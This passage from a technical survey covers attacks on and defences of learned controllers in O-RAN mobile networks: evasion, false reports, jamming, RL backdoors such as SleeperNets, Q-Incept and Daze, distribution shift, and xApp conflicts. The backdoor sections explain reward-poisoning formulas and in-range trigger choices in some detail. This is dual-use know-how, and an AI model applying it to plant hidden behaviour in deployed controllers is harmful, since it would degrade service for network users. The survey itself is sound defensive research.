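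Defensive distillation trains two models of the same design, a teacher and a student. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the correct labels. A setting called the temperature, T, softens these probabilities. If the model's raw score for label i is zᵢ, the probability of that label is

Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

With raw scores of 4 for "interference" and 0 for "clear", the probabilities are 98% and 2% at temperature T = 1, but 60% and 40% at T = 10. The softer probabilities also indicate how close an input is to the boundary between labels. Training the student model on them is meant to give it a smoother boundary and a gradient that is less useful to an attacker.

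Distillation did little to protect the xApp against the black-box attack. The attacker had to increase the average distance by only 0.05 to succeed. Adversarial training raised the required average distance by 0.16, to 0.35. It also protected the rApp better overall, although distillation was better at low values of ε.

Chiejina and colleagues had found the opposite. In their white-box tests, distillation restored accuracy to 96% for the spectrum-image classifier and 98.3% for the KPM classifier, while adversarial training helped much less. Differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. Chiejina and colleagues trained on inputs perturbed with a single ε of 0.02 and then attacked with values up to 0.1, so their adversarial training covered only weak attacks. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that they got their result because distillation works mainly by making the model's own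 gradient less useful, and an attacker can use a surrogate's gradient instead. If they are right, a white-box test can make distillation look safer than it is.

The drawbacks of these defences are less clear than the benefits. Adversarial training needed eight times as many training images, and Kirana and colleagues warn that the extra computation may be too much for some networks. They also warn that a model can overfit to the attacks it trained on and do worse against new ones. Gajjar and colleagues generated their training perturbations with DenseNet, the same surrogate the attacker used, so their result may overstate the protection against an attacker who uses a different one. They give no figures for how either defence affects accuracy on unaltered inputs, which an operator would need because most inputs are unaltered.

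### A cell that misreports to a shared controller

The attacks described so far all require access to data on the RIC. A base station can mislead a controller without this access, because the controller relies on the base station's own reports. The risk is greatest where several operators share a network. When a user connects through another company's cell, the user's own operator may pay that company, which could give the company a financial reason to misreport.

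*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious operator that exploits this arrangement to attack a group of traffic-steering xApps like the one in the previous section. The operator trains a surrogate of the model that predicts service quality and uses it to find small changes to its own cell's measurements that would raise the predicted quality. It then reports the altered measurements through the normal channel, and the xApps move more users to its cell.

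The researchers ran the xApps on the O-RAN SC's RIC software and connected them to a simulated network with six cells and 50 moving users. When one cell misreported, its average number of users rose from 4.27 to 10.61. The paper describes this as "248.5% greater", but the increase is 148.5%, because 248.5% is the ratio of the two figures. Almost all the extra users came from one other cell, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. In a second scenario, two cells misreported, and both gained users. The results cover only the number of users per cell, so they do not show how much service suffered. The gain depends on the layout, because a cell that already served most of the users would have little to gain.

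Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector that can run as an xApp. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. For each cell, one autoencoder learns to compress the cell's normal reports. Another learns to reconstruct those reports from the compressed version and the average of the other cells' compressed reports. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, the detector marks the cell's report as untrusted.

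The detector classified 99.2% of the test samples correctly and detected every malicious one. An autoencoder that used only the cell's own reports was 91.7% accurate, so comparison with other cells helped. The detector's main training used only normal data, so it did not need examples of each attack.

The detector would be somewhat less useful on a real network than its accuracy figure suggests. The published results imply that about 18% of the test samples were malicious and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the normal ones. If only one report in a thousand were malicious on a real network, about nine out of ten alarms would be false. Judging several consecutive reports together eliminated false alarms in the test but made the detector miss some additional attacks. The malicious cell's reports were also not designed to avoid detection. An operator that knew about the detector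 could look for changes that mislead the steering xApps but remain easy to reconstruct, though it would probably gain less.

### False reports from phones

Phones regularly report how well they receive the base station's signal, and the base station uses these reports to decide how to transmit. One report, the rank indicator, gives the number of separate data streams the phone can receive at once. In *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026) simulated a phone that reports more streams than it can receive.

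Their target was an ordinary proportional fair scheduler, which contains no learned model. In each time slot, this scheduler serves the user with the highest score:

score = rate the user could receive now / average rate delivered to that user recently

The formula favours users with a good signal but also gives a turn to those who have recently received little data. In the simulation, each user's average delivered rate after a slot is 95% of its previous value plus 5% of the data just delivered. The malicious phone reports at least one stream too many, so it cannot decode what the base station sends. As its average delivered rate falls towards zero, its score becomes very high and the scheduler selects it again.

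With four phones in the cell, the malicious phone's share of the downlink slots rose from about a quarter to 94–95%. It received no usable data, so the attack only denies service to others. The longest wait for one of the other phones in a 100 ms run averaged 41–56 ms. A round-robin scheduler, which serves each user in turn, still gave every phone a quarter of the slots.

An xApp would have difficulty detecting the problem. KPMs often arrive once a second, and a one-second average can cover about twenty such waits. Throughput figures help little, because one phone receives nothing under either scheduler. The operator needs a record of which phone received the PRBs in each slot to tell the two cases apart, and Barker and colleagues propose keeping one in the distributed unit.

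The experiment also shows that a controller without a learned model can be vulnerable to false reports. The scheduler is vulnerable because it relies on an unchecked report and gives a phone more capacity when delivery fails. A learned scheduler that used the same report in a similar way would still have this weakness.

An attacker can spread false reports across many devices. *False-CSI Attacks in Power-Domain NOMA for 6G* (2026), a survey of false channel reports in networks where several users share the same frequency at different power levels, argues that many slightly false reports may do more harm than one obvious outlier. This is a concern for networks with many cheap sensors, though the survey presents it as a possibility, not a measured result.

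### Jamming that distorts measurements and rewards

A jammer can cause false measurements without controlling any device on the network. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Intel, attacked a simulated xApp that decides which cell each user should connect to. The xApp represented cells and users as a graph linked by signal strength, and had learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The researchers judged it by the coverage rate, the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of users exceed. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of a simple rule that connects each user to the strongest cell.

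An attacker who could directly change the model's inputs cut the coverage rate by up to about half, leaving it below the simple rule's rate. A jammer that distorted users' signal measurements cut it by up to 25%. When the jammer could reach only 10 of the 50 users, the coverage rate fell by 15%. The network's total capacity hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that figure would miss the harm to the worst-served users.

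Adversarial training against such attacks improved the coverage rate by about 15% compared with the undefended policy, but it no longer helped under the strongest jamming. A different method continued to work under that jamming. It penalises the policy during training if a small change in its inputs would change its preferred action.

The researchers tested the simple rule with random noise and the learned policy with noise calculated to do the most damage, so the comparison cannot show which would do better against an attacker who targeted it. The rule looked more robust in these tests, and its coverage rate rose slightly when the measurements became noisy.

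Jamming can also affect what a policy learns. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated a base station that keeps learning how to divide 11 PRBs between three slices. The attacker jams some transmissions so that they fail, which lowers the reward and makes good decisions look bad. It cannot alter the policy's inputs, which stay inside the base station. In this report's terms, the attack is both poisoning and interference.

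The jammer could block at most 5 physical resource blocks (PRBs) at a time. The video slice needed 5, the low-latency slice 3 and the sensor slice 1. The attacker, itself a reinforcement-learning policy, learned to leave the video slice alone and jam the other two together, because this caused more failures for the same effort. Those two slices then missed their service targets much more often, while the video slice was almost unaffected.

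Some of this harm would occur with any controller, because a jammed transmission fails however well the controller divides the PRBs. The recovery period gives better evidence that the jamming affected the policy. After the jamming stopped, the rewards took some time to return to their earlier level, and the low-latency and sensor slices recovered more slowly than the video slice. This evidence is not conclusive, because the service targets cover the previous 20 time slots and so still include failures from the jamming for a while. As with other false measurements, jamming can change the policy only if the controller trains on live data.

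### Checking reports against one another

Most proposed defences look for reports that are inconsistent with each other. *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (2025) applies this idea to a single phone, whose signal quality, error rate, timing and assigned PRBs normally change in related ways. The combination can be physically implausible even when each figure looks normal by itself. Barker and colleagues propose a similar check inside the base station, which would compare the number of streams a phone reports with the station's own measurements before the scheduler uses that number.

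A controller can also check measurements from one source against those from others. *Feasible but Not Safe* (2026) studies a learned policy that assigns users to many small access points. These access points report on interference between the same pairs of users, so if two users interfere with each other, several access points should report it. A check based on this overlap caught an access point that falsified its reports about 99.5% of the time, with about 1% false alarms.

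The same study tested a simpler safeguard, which corrects any plan that breaks the network's physical rules. The correction removed every violation when the attacker falsified figures that the rules did not use. When the attacker falsified the interference reports, which the rules did use, 12% of the corrected plans were still physically impossible. Adding the check between access points reduced this to 4%. A safety rule is therefore reliable only if the attacker cannot falsify the data it depends on, and a plan that obeys every rule can still give users poor service.

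Comparing reports from different sources becomes less useful when one attacker controls several of those sources. A single false report stands out because it differs from the others, but a group of compromised phones or access points could send false reports that match.

Where a check is placed also limits what it can catch. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) describes a detector that looks for unusual patterns in KPMs over time. It assumes that the RIC is trustworthy and that any tampering happens before the measurements arrive, either at the base station or on the E2 interface. This threat model covers a misreporting cell, but not a malicious xApp that later alters data in the shared data layer. Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the data in that layer and the behaviour of the applications that use it, but they did not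 test either suggestion.

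## Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually during training. The input pattern that activates it is called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so it can pass ordinary tests. Unlike an evasion attack, which exploits a weakness the model already has, a backdoor is a weakness the attacker creates, knowing in advance which input will work.

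Backdoors first appeared in classifiers, where the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and a wrong label. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the attacker changes the policy's rewards instead. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was the first to demonstrate this, using policies that play Atari games.

### How altered rewards teach a hidden response

The attacker chooses a trigger and a target action, which is the action it wants the policy to take whenever the trigger appears. During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of the states by overwriting some of the values the policy reads. In those states, the attacker also replaces the reward with a high one if the policy took the target action and a low one otherwise. The poisoning budget is the share of training states the attacker may alter.

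Suppose a slicing xApp has only two actions, keeping the video slice at 30 PRBs or cutting it to 3. Video traffic is heavy, so keeping the PRBs is correct. The attacker's target action is cutting them.

| State | Reward for keeping 30 PRBs | Reward for cutting to 3 PRBs | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.8 | −0.6 | Keep |
| Stamped with the trigger | −1 (originally +0.8) | +1 (originally −0.6) | Cut |

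The policy can learn both rules because the trigger distinguishes the states where each one applies. The rules would conflict if the trigger values were also common in ordinary states, so an attacker does best with values that are rare or absent in normal data.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. The first is the attack success rate, the share of triggered states in which the policy takes the target action. The second is the policy's return without the trigger, compared with that of a clean policy. A lower return means the backdoor harms normal performance, which might lead to its detection.

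Kiourti and colleagues used a 3 × 3 pixel patch as the trigger and rewards of +1 and −1. Stamping this patch on 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make a policy play badly whenever the patch appeared. In the strong version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the policy's choice in stamped states, forcing the target action in half of them and another action in the rest. In the weak version, the attacker has to wait for the policy to take the target action by itself.

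### Why a fixed reward change can fail

A policy is trained to maximise its discounted return, so later rewards can outweigh the bonus an attacker adds. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that fixed reward changes cannot work on every task, and found that a fixed bonus can also spoil normal behaviour. In one of their examples, the policy takes a slow route instead of a fast one because the slow route earns more bonuses.

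Their own attack, SleeperNets, waits until the end of an episode, which is one complete run through the training task. By then the attacker can see which rewards followed each action and can cancel them out. If s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected return from it, the reward in a stamped state becomes

R′ = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and R′ = −γV(s′) for any other action.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γV(s′), so the γV(s′) term cancels out, leaving a value of 1 for the target action and 0 for all other actions. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier to keep the value of the preceding ordinary state unchanged.

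The disadvantage is that the altered rewards can be very large. In the game Q*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6. A simple range check would detect these rewards, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes much of the attack's effect.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) presents Q-Incept, an attack designed to keep rewards within their normal range. It falsifies the replay memory, the stored record of states, actions and rewards from which the policy learns. The attacker looks for steps where the policy's action led to a high return, adds the trigger to the state, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The policy then learns that the target action led to the high return, although it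 took a different action.

The next table compares these attacks in a network version of an example from the Q-Incept paper. Neither action brings an immediate reward. If the xApp keeps the PRBs, it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9 when γ = 0.9. If it cuts them, the users leave and it earns nothing more. The figures are for a stamped state.

| Attack | Keep: now + later | Keep: total | Cut: now + later | Cut: total | What the policy learns |
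|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 9 | 9 | 0 + 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Fixed change of ±1 | −1 + 9 | 8 | 1 + 0 | 1 | Keep |
| SleeperNets | −9 + 9 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 | Cut |
| Q-Incept | 0 + 9 | 9 | 1 + 9 | 10 | Cut |

A fixed change would have to exceed ±4.5 to work here, and the required size grows as γ approaches 1.

When Rathbun and colleagues limited all the attacks to normal rewards, Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time in four Atari games with budgets of 0.1% to 0.3%. SleeperNets' success rate ranged from 0% in Frogger to 100% in Breakout. In a simulated task of defending a computer network, with a budget of 1%, Q-Incept succeeded 93% of the time, while the other two attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time.

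### Choosing fewer states to poison

The fourth attack, BadRL, reduces the number of changes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, estimate how much harm the target action would do in each state:

attack value = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, target action)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The attacker adds a trigger only to states with a high attack value and tailors it to each state. This reduced the share of poisoned training steps to 0.003%, about an eighth of TrojDRL's.

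In the *SleeperNets* tests, which allowed large rewards, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in all six tasks. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 57% to almost 100%, and BadRL's from 0.2% to 99%. However, BadRL used a fixed, hand-made trigger in those tests, so its results probably understate what the full attack can do.

The four attacks require different access to the training process.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | What else the attacker needs |
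|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | States and rewards, and in the strong version actions | At each step | Nothing further |
| BadRL | The same, but in few, well-chosen steps | At each step | A simulator of the clean task, to estimate Q |
| SleeperNets | States and rewards | After each episode | The record of the whole episode |
| Q-Incept | States, actions and rewards in the stored record | After each episode | An estimate of Q, which the attacker can learn from the same records |

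A vendor that trains the model has all of this access. It can also ignore reward limits, because nobody else sees the training. The limits matter when an operator trains its own model and an intruder has to avoid notice. Such an intruder would usually need control of the training server. Rathbun and colleagues suggest in *SleeperNets* that changing a stored dataset could be enough if training is offline, but they did not test this.

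### A backdoor in a slicing xApp

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) built a framework, MalO-RAN, to test TrojDRL and SleeperNets on an O-RAN controller. They trained the controller's policy offline on measurements from Colosseum, the emulator used for *ColO-RAN*. The policy chooses one of 21 ways to divide 50 PRBs among a video, a sensor and a low-latency slice. Its reward depends on how many PRBs each slice receives relative to the number it requests. The target action gives the video slice 3 PRBs, the smallest share available. An attacker might want this to harm a competitor's customers.

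The researchers tested two sets of trigger values, one within the normal range of the measurements and one outside it.

| Trigger set | Measurement | Values in the data | Trigger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range | Connected users | 1 to 20, but never 19 | 19 |
| In range | Power headroom | 0 or 31 | 15 |
| Impossible | Data waiting to be sent (bytes) | 0 to 184,665 | −1 |
| Impossible | Downlink throughput (Mbit/s) | 0 to 13.9 | −2 |
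| Impossible | Downlink packets sent | 0 to 571 | −3 |

Power headroom is a phone's report of how much further it could raise its transmitting power. The next table gives attack success rates averaged over three sizes of reward change.

| Poisoning budget | SleeperNets, in range | SleeperNets, impossible | TrojDRL, in range | TrojDRL, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
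| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A policy that chose at random among the 21 splits would take the target action 4.8% of the time. TrojDRL stayed well below that rate at every budget, as did SleeperNets at budgets of 0.5% and 25%.

Lacava and colleagues attribute TrojDRL's failure to its fixed reward changes, which cannot adapt to different states, and to the difficulty of poisoning a policy with so many actions. The size of the changes may also have mattered, since they tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested fixed rewards on 38 backdoor designs in six tasks and found no single value that worked for all of them. Their own attack adjusts the reward during training, based on how well the policy is learning both its normal task and the backdoor.

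The collapse of SleeperNets at a budget of 25% is harder to explain, and Lacava and colleagues offer two tentative reasons. The policy may learn to ignore the poisoned measurements because they no longer fit the rewards. Alternatively, the altered rewards may dominate early training so much that the policy always chooses the target action, with or without the trigger, and the attack algorithm then stops reinforcing the link between the trigger and the action. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the measured success rate, because a policy that always chose the target action would also choose it when the trigger appeared. Its success rate should therefore be close to 100%, unless the study counted successes differently.

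Operators cannot rely on these budgets as safe limits. The researchers stopped training after 150,000 episodes because a longer run would have favoured the attacker, but a malicious vendor could train for longer and try many settings. Planting a backdoor can still be difficult. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes early success with simple backdoors in reinforcement learning, but mixed results with more complex changes in behaviour or several interacting policies.

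### Why 19 users and a headroom of 15 are hard to notice

A range check would catch the impossible trigger, since a queue cannot hold −1 bytes. It would accept the in-range trigger, with 19 users in a cell that normally has between 1 and 20 and a power headroom of 15 on a scale from 0 to 31. The in-range trigger worked about as well, so an attacker loses almost nothing by using it.

Both trigger values are plausible, but neither occurs in the data. The trigger therefore never appears in an ordinary state during training, so no training example contradicts the hidden rule. Validation on held-out data from the same source would also never set off the backdoor, however many records it used. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to try values that are missing from the data, in the right combination.

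An operator could flag every value missing from the training data, but this would also flag harmless new conditions. The in-range trigger has its own weakness, because plausible values can occur by chance. On a network whose phones report a wider range of power headroom, the combination might appear without an attacker, and the slice would lose its capacity for no obvious reason.

### The attack on a running network

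Lacava and colleagues then installed a poisoned xApp on a near-real-time RIC in Colosseum. They used the SleeperNets version with the in-range trigger and a 10% budget. One user in the video slice received a continuous download. For about 21 seconds the xApp behaved normally and gave the slice around 30 PRBs. When the researchers introduced the trigger, the allocation fell to 3 PRBs and the user's throughput dropped by 87% on average. The slice recovered briefly whenever the trigger failed, as expected with a success rate of about 91%.

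The amount of data waiting at the base station also fell by about half. The download used TCP, a protocol that slows the sender when the network cannot keep up. An operator who saw less traffic and a shorter queue might conclude that demand had dropped.

An attacker still needs access during operation to deliver the backdoor's trigger, either by altering measurements on the E2 interface or through an application that can write to the shared data layer. An attacker with that access could try an evasion attack instead, but the backdoor is more dependable. It forced a chosen action about 90% of the time with two plausible values. The evasion attack on the power-saving rApp in the previous section was less reliable and needed very large changes to the inputs, although the two controllers differ too much for an exact comparison.

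The run had only one user in one slice, so it cannot show how the attack would affect a busy cell or whether other slices would benefit from the freed PRBs. This setup also made the trigger easier to expose than it would be in practice, because a report of 19 users came from a cell that had one, and any independent count of users would have revealed the discrepancy. The results apply to a strong attacker, who trained the model. Lacava and colleagues left weak attackers to future work.

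### Infected components and edited weights

The vendor is the most obvious source of a backdoor. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* notes that WG11 lists backdoors among the risks of buying rApps. It adds that operators may install an externally trained model directly or train it further first. An honest vendor can also deliver a corrupted model if its training tools are malicious or someone alters the model before the vendor signs it.

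*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated both possibilities on Atari games. The first attack, TrojanentRL, places malicious code in the rollout buffer, a software component that stores the policy's recent experience during training. Developers usually download this component and rarely inspect it. The malicious version plants the backdoor in every model trained with it, so retraining from scratch does not help unless the developer also replaces the component. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in three of six games, but only 23% to 31% in the other three. TrojDRL's results showed a similar pattern in the same tests.

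The second attack, InfrectroRL, needs no training or training data and takes minutes of computing time. The attacker edits some of a trained model's weights so that one neuron in each layer acts as a switch. The switch stays off for ordinary inputs and pushes the output towards the target action when the trigger appears. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in all six games, and the models kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance when the trigger was absent.

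InfrectroRL also evaded two published defences, BIRD and SHINE. In the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, policies with a TrojDRL backdoor still scored about 20 or more when the trigger was present and either defence was active. Policies whose weights InfrectroRL had edited scored about −20 under the same conditions.

The O-RAN signature checks would detect changes made to a model's weights after the vendor signed it, but not a backdoor in a model that the vendor had downloaded and built into its xApp before signing.

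### Untrusted simulators

The maker of a simulator can plant a backdoor without access to the rewards. Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, and the agent developer's code calculates the reward. All four attacks described earlier need to alter rewards, so the maker of such a simulator could not use them.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, found a way around this with an attack called Daze. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulation continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the policy's actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions usually lead to poor results, so the developer's own reward function penalizes the policy for not taking the target action.

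A slicing simulator, for example, could divide the PRBs at random for the next few reports whenever the policy failed to take the target action after the trigger appeared. Queues would grow and the reward would fall. The policy would learn to take the target action in that state to avoid the penalty, while its behaviour in ordinary states would hardly change.

Daze succeeded 92% to 99% of the time in three simulated robot tasks with a budget of 1%, and 98% to almost 100% of the time in four Atari games with a budget of 0.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed about as well as clean ones. The researchers also transferred poisoned policies to real robots, which they describe as a first for backdoors in reinforcement learning. With the trigger in view, one robot accelerated into an intersection and crashed, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying.

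Nobody seems to have tested this attack on a network controller, but it is relevant to O-RAN because offline training often relies on simulated networks. Rathbun and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly. Existing methods compare suspicious inputs with clean data, which a developer does not have if all the data come from the malicious simulator. The random actions also resemble domain randomisation, a common practice in which developers vary the simulation to make a policy more robust.

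As an immediate precaution, they recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, either open-source or built in-house, though an inspection can miss a backdoor. Training only on measurements from a real network would avoid the simulator, but the developer would then have to trust whoever recorded and stored them.

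## Failures without an attacker: changed conditions and conflicting controllers

A learned controller can make harmful decisions even when nobody has tampered with its data, code or model. This can happen when the network differs from the one that produced the training data, or when a second controller has an opposing goal.

### When the network no longer matches the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. In a mobile network, traffic changes with the time of day and the apps people use, and a new cell alters the interference around it. Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, add that cells differ in size, antennas and bandwidth, so a policy trained on data from a few cells often does poorly in others. Training a separate model for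 every cell would leave an operator with thousands of models to maintain for each function.

The measurements can also change while the network stays the same. Phones from different makers may report different signal quality under identical radio conditions. *xDevSM* describes a monitoring xApp that received different sets of KPMs from two open-source base station programs, even though both used the same standard reporting format. Mayhoub and colleagues note that some KPM definitions follow 3GPP's and others extend them, and that definitions have changed between versions of the specifications.

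For example, suppose a slice is allowed 20 of a cell's 50 PRBs and is using 10. If a software update redefines "PRB use" from a share of the cell to a share of the slice's allowance, the reported figure jumps from 20% to 50%. A policy trained on the old definition would respond as if traffic had surged.

Demirel and colleagues at Ericsson measured how changes in traffic affect their policies for link adaptation, which selects one of 28 modulation and coding settings for each transmission. A higher setting carries more data but fails more often when the signal is poor. The base station makes this choice faster than an xApp can act, but an xApp's policy can overfit to its training conditions in the same way.

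The researchers trained two policies with identical neural networks on equal numbers of simulated networks. They trained one only on full-buffer traffic, in which every user always has data waiting, and the other on a random mixture of traffic types, cell sizes, bandwidths and user speeds. The two did equally well on full-buffer traffic, but the narrowly trained policy did much worse on unfamiliar traffic. The broadly trained policy's gain was about four times as large on bursty mobile broadband traffic and about twice as large on mixed traffic. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether these factors compare throughput itself or the improvement over a standard method without learning.

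Interference probably explains much of the difference. Full-buffer traffic keeps the whole frequency band busy, so interference is steady, whereas bursty traffic makes it rise and fall. Broad training did not appear to reduce performance on full-buffer traffic, where it beat the standard method by about 10%, or 20% for users moving at 100 to 200 km/h. However, both training and testing used a simulator, which may leave out changes that occur on a live network.

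Operators can also adapt a model after the change. *RANPilot* (2026) tested a system that does this on a 5G network with real transmissions and reports that three AI applications worked better after reconfigurations and spent much less time out of service. Reusing a policy from another network is riskier. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) warns of negative transfer, in which experience from a very different network makes the policy worse.

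### Why offline training misjudges rare actions

Offline training can produce a poor policy even if the network never changes. *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) explains that training also requires evaluating combinations of states and actions missing from the stored data.

Suppose the records for one traffic level contain 10,000 decisions among three splits of the PRBs. The value of a split is its expected return, Q(s, a).

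| Split | Times in the data | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3,990 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The ten uses of split C happened to come just before traffic fell, so its estimate is far too high. The policy chooses C because it has the highest estimate. During online training, the policy would try C, receive poor rewards and lower the estimate, but offline training provides no new rewards to correct it. With many rarely used actions, some estimates will be too high by chance, and the policy will tend to choose those actions.

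The error also spreads to other states, because many methods use the highest estimate in the next state to calculate an action's value. Here that estimate is 7 when it should be 5. With γ = 0.9, this adds 1.8 to the estimate for any action that leads to this state.

Conservative Q-learning reduces such errors by adding a penalty to the training loss. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), which applies the method to handover settings, gives the penalty as

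α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the actions in the data]

In the example, the first term is 7.17 and the second is 4.60, so the penalty is 2.57α. Split C dominates the first term but barely affects the second, so training lowers C's estimate and raises those of A and B. A larger α keeps the policy closer to past practice, but may also make it reject a rare action that really is better.

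*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) compared conservative Q-learning with two methods based on decision transformers, which learn from whole sequences of past decisions. In a simulated mobile network with random variation in signals and user movement, conservative Q-learning produced more robust policies. Conservative Q-learning offers less protection against distribution shift, because actions that were common in the training data may be wrong under new conditions.

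### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Two controllers that each work well alone can cause a failure together. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, point out that a single vendor can reconcile its control programs during design, but xApps from different vendors have no shared design stage. The O-RAN Alliance divides the resulting conflicts into three kinds. The examples below come from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) and *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025).

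- In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter to different values. A slice-management xApp and a load-balancing xApp might both change the number of PRBs in a slice.
- In an indirect conflict, two xApps set different parameters that affect the same measurement. One might change a user's PRBs while the other changes the transmit power, and both affect throughput.
- In an implicit conflict, the xApps have different parameters and different goals, but one interferes with the other through a link that is not visible in advance. An energy-efficiency xApp might switch off radio units just as a slice-management xApp needs capacity for a demanding service.

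The RIC can detect a direct conflict by comparing commands. Detecting an indirect conflict also requires information about which parameters affect which measurements. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes that an implicit conflict may become evident only during operation. The boundary between indirect and implicit conflicts varies somewhat between papers and depends on how well the operator understands the network.

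### An energy-saving xApp against a throughput xApp

Suppose an energy-saving xApp removes 3 PRBs from a video slice every second, and a throughput xApp adds 3 PRBs every second, so the slice alternates between 27 and 24 PRBs. Each PRB carries 0.5 Mbit/s, as in the earlier slicing example, so the slice needs 26 PRBs to meet video demand of 13 Mbit/s. How long it has too few PRBs depends on how soon the throughput xApp acts after the energy-saving one.

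| Delay before PRBs return | Average PRBs | Average capacity (Mbit/s) | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 26.4 | 13.2 | Clears every second |
| 0.5 s | 25.5 | 12.75 | Grows by 0.25 Mbit every second |
| 0.8 s | 24.6 | 12.3 | Grows by 0.7 Mbit every second |

Restarting one xApp could change this delay and turn a harmless conflict into a growing queue, even though neither program has changed. If the xApps act at different rates, the faster one prevails. For example, if an energy-saving xApp removes 3 PRBs every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp adds 3 every 10 seconds, 15 PRBs are removed for every 3 added.

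Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, tested a similar pair of xApps on Colosseum, also with steps of 3 PRBs. They first ran each xApp alone and recorded the distribution of its PRB allocations and the resulting KPMs. They then predicted the combined result by weighting each xApp's distribution by how often it acts. If xApp i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

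wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ)

An xApp that acts every 2 seconds therefore has a weight of 0.83 against 0.17 for one that acts every 10 seconds.

The researchers compared distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. When each xApp ran alone, the gap between their distributions was 0.99 for PRBs but only 0.34 for throughput, partly because traffic was light. An operator who watched only throughput could therefore miss a severe conflict that would matter once traffic grew.

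The throughput predictions were within 0.17 of the measured distributions. The worst PRB prediction was off by 0.45, in the run where the energy-saving xApp acted more often. Unlike the simplified xApp in the table, this one left enough PRBs to meet requests, so the allocation rarely fell as low as predicted. The method assumes that an xApp behaves the same alone as beside a competitor, which may not hold if each reacts strongly to the other's actions.

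A simple priority rule can stop a direct conflict. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025), two xApps repeatedly set contradictory PRB allocations on a network with real transmissions. Giving one xApp precedence reduced throughput variability by 78% without lowering total throughput. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this test did not cover indirect or implicit conflicts, and that most research on conflict algorithms starts in simulation.

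### SafeSlice: checking one controller's actions

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn a high return while keeping some cost, such as delay, below a limit. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, apply this idea to a slicing controller for video, voice and virtual reality (VR) gaming. They set one limit on the long-term average delay and another on the delay in each 100 ms control period. The first limit enters through the reward, which gives equal weight to saving PRBs and keeping delay low. The second relies on a separate safety layer:

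1. The policy reads each slice's share of recent traffic and proposes a split of the PRBs.
2. A second model, trained on past decisions and their results, predicts the average delay the split would cause.
3. If the prediction is within the limit for every slice, the split takes effect.
4. Otherwise, the safety layer finds all the splits with acceptable predictions and selects the one closest to the proposal.
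5. The controller measures the actual delay and reward, and the policy continues to learn from them.

If a is the proposed split, the safety layer selects the a′ that minimises

½‖a′ − a‖², subject to Ĉᵢ(s, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every slice i

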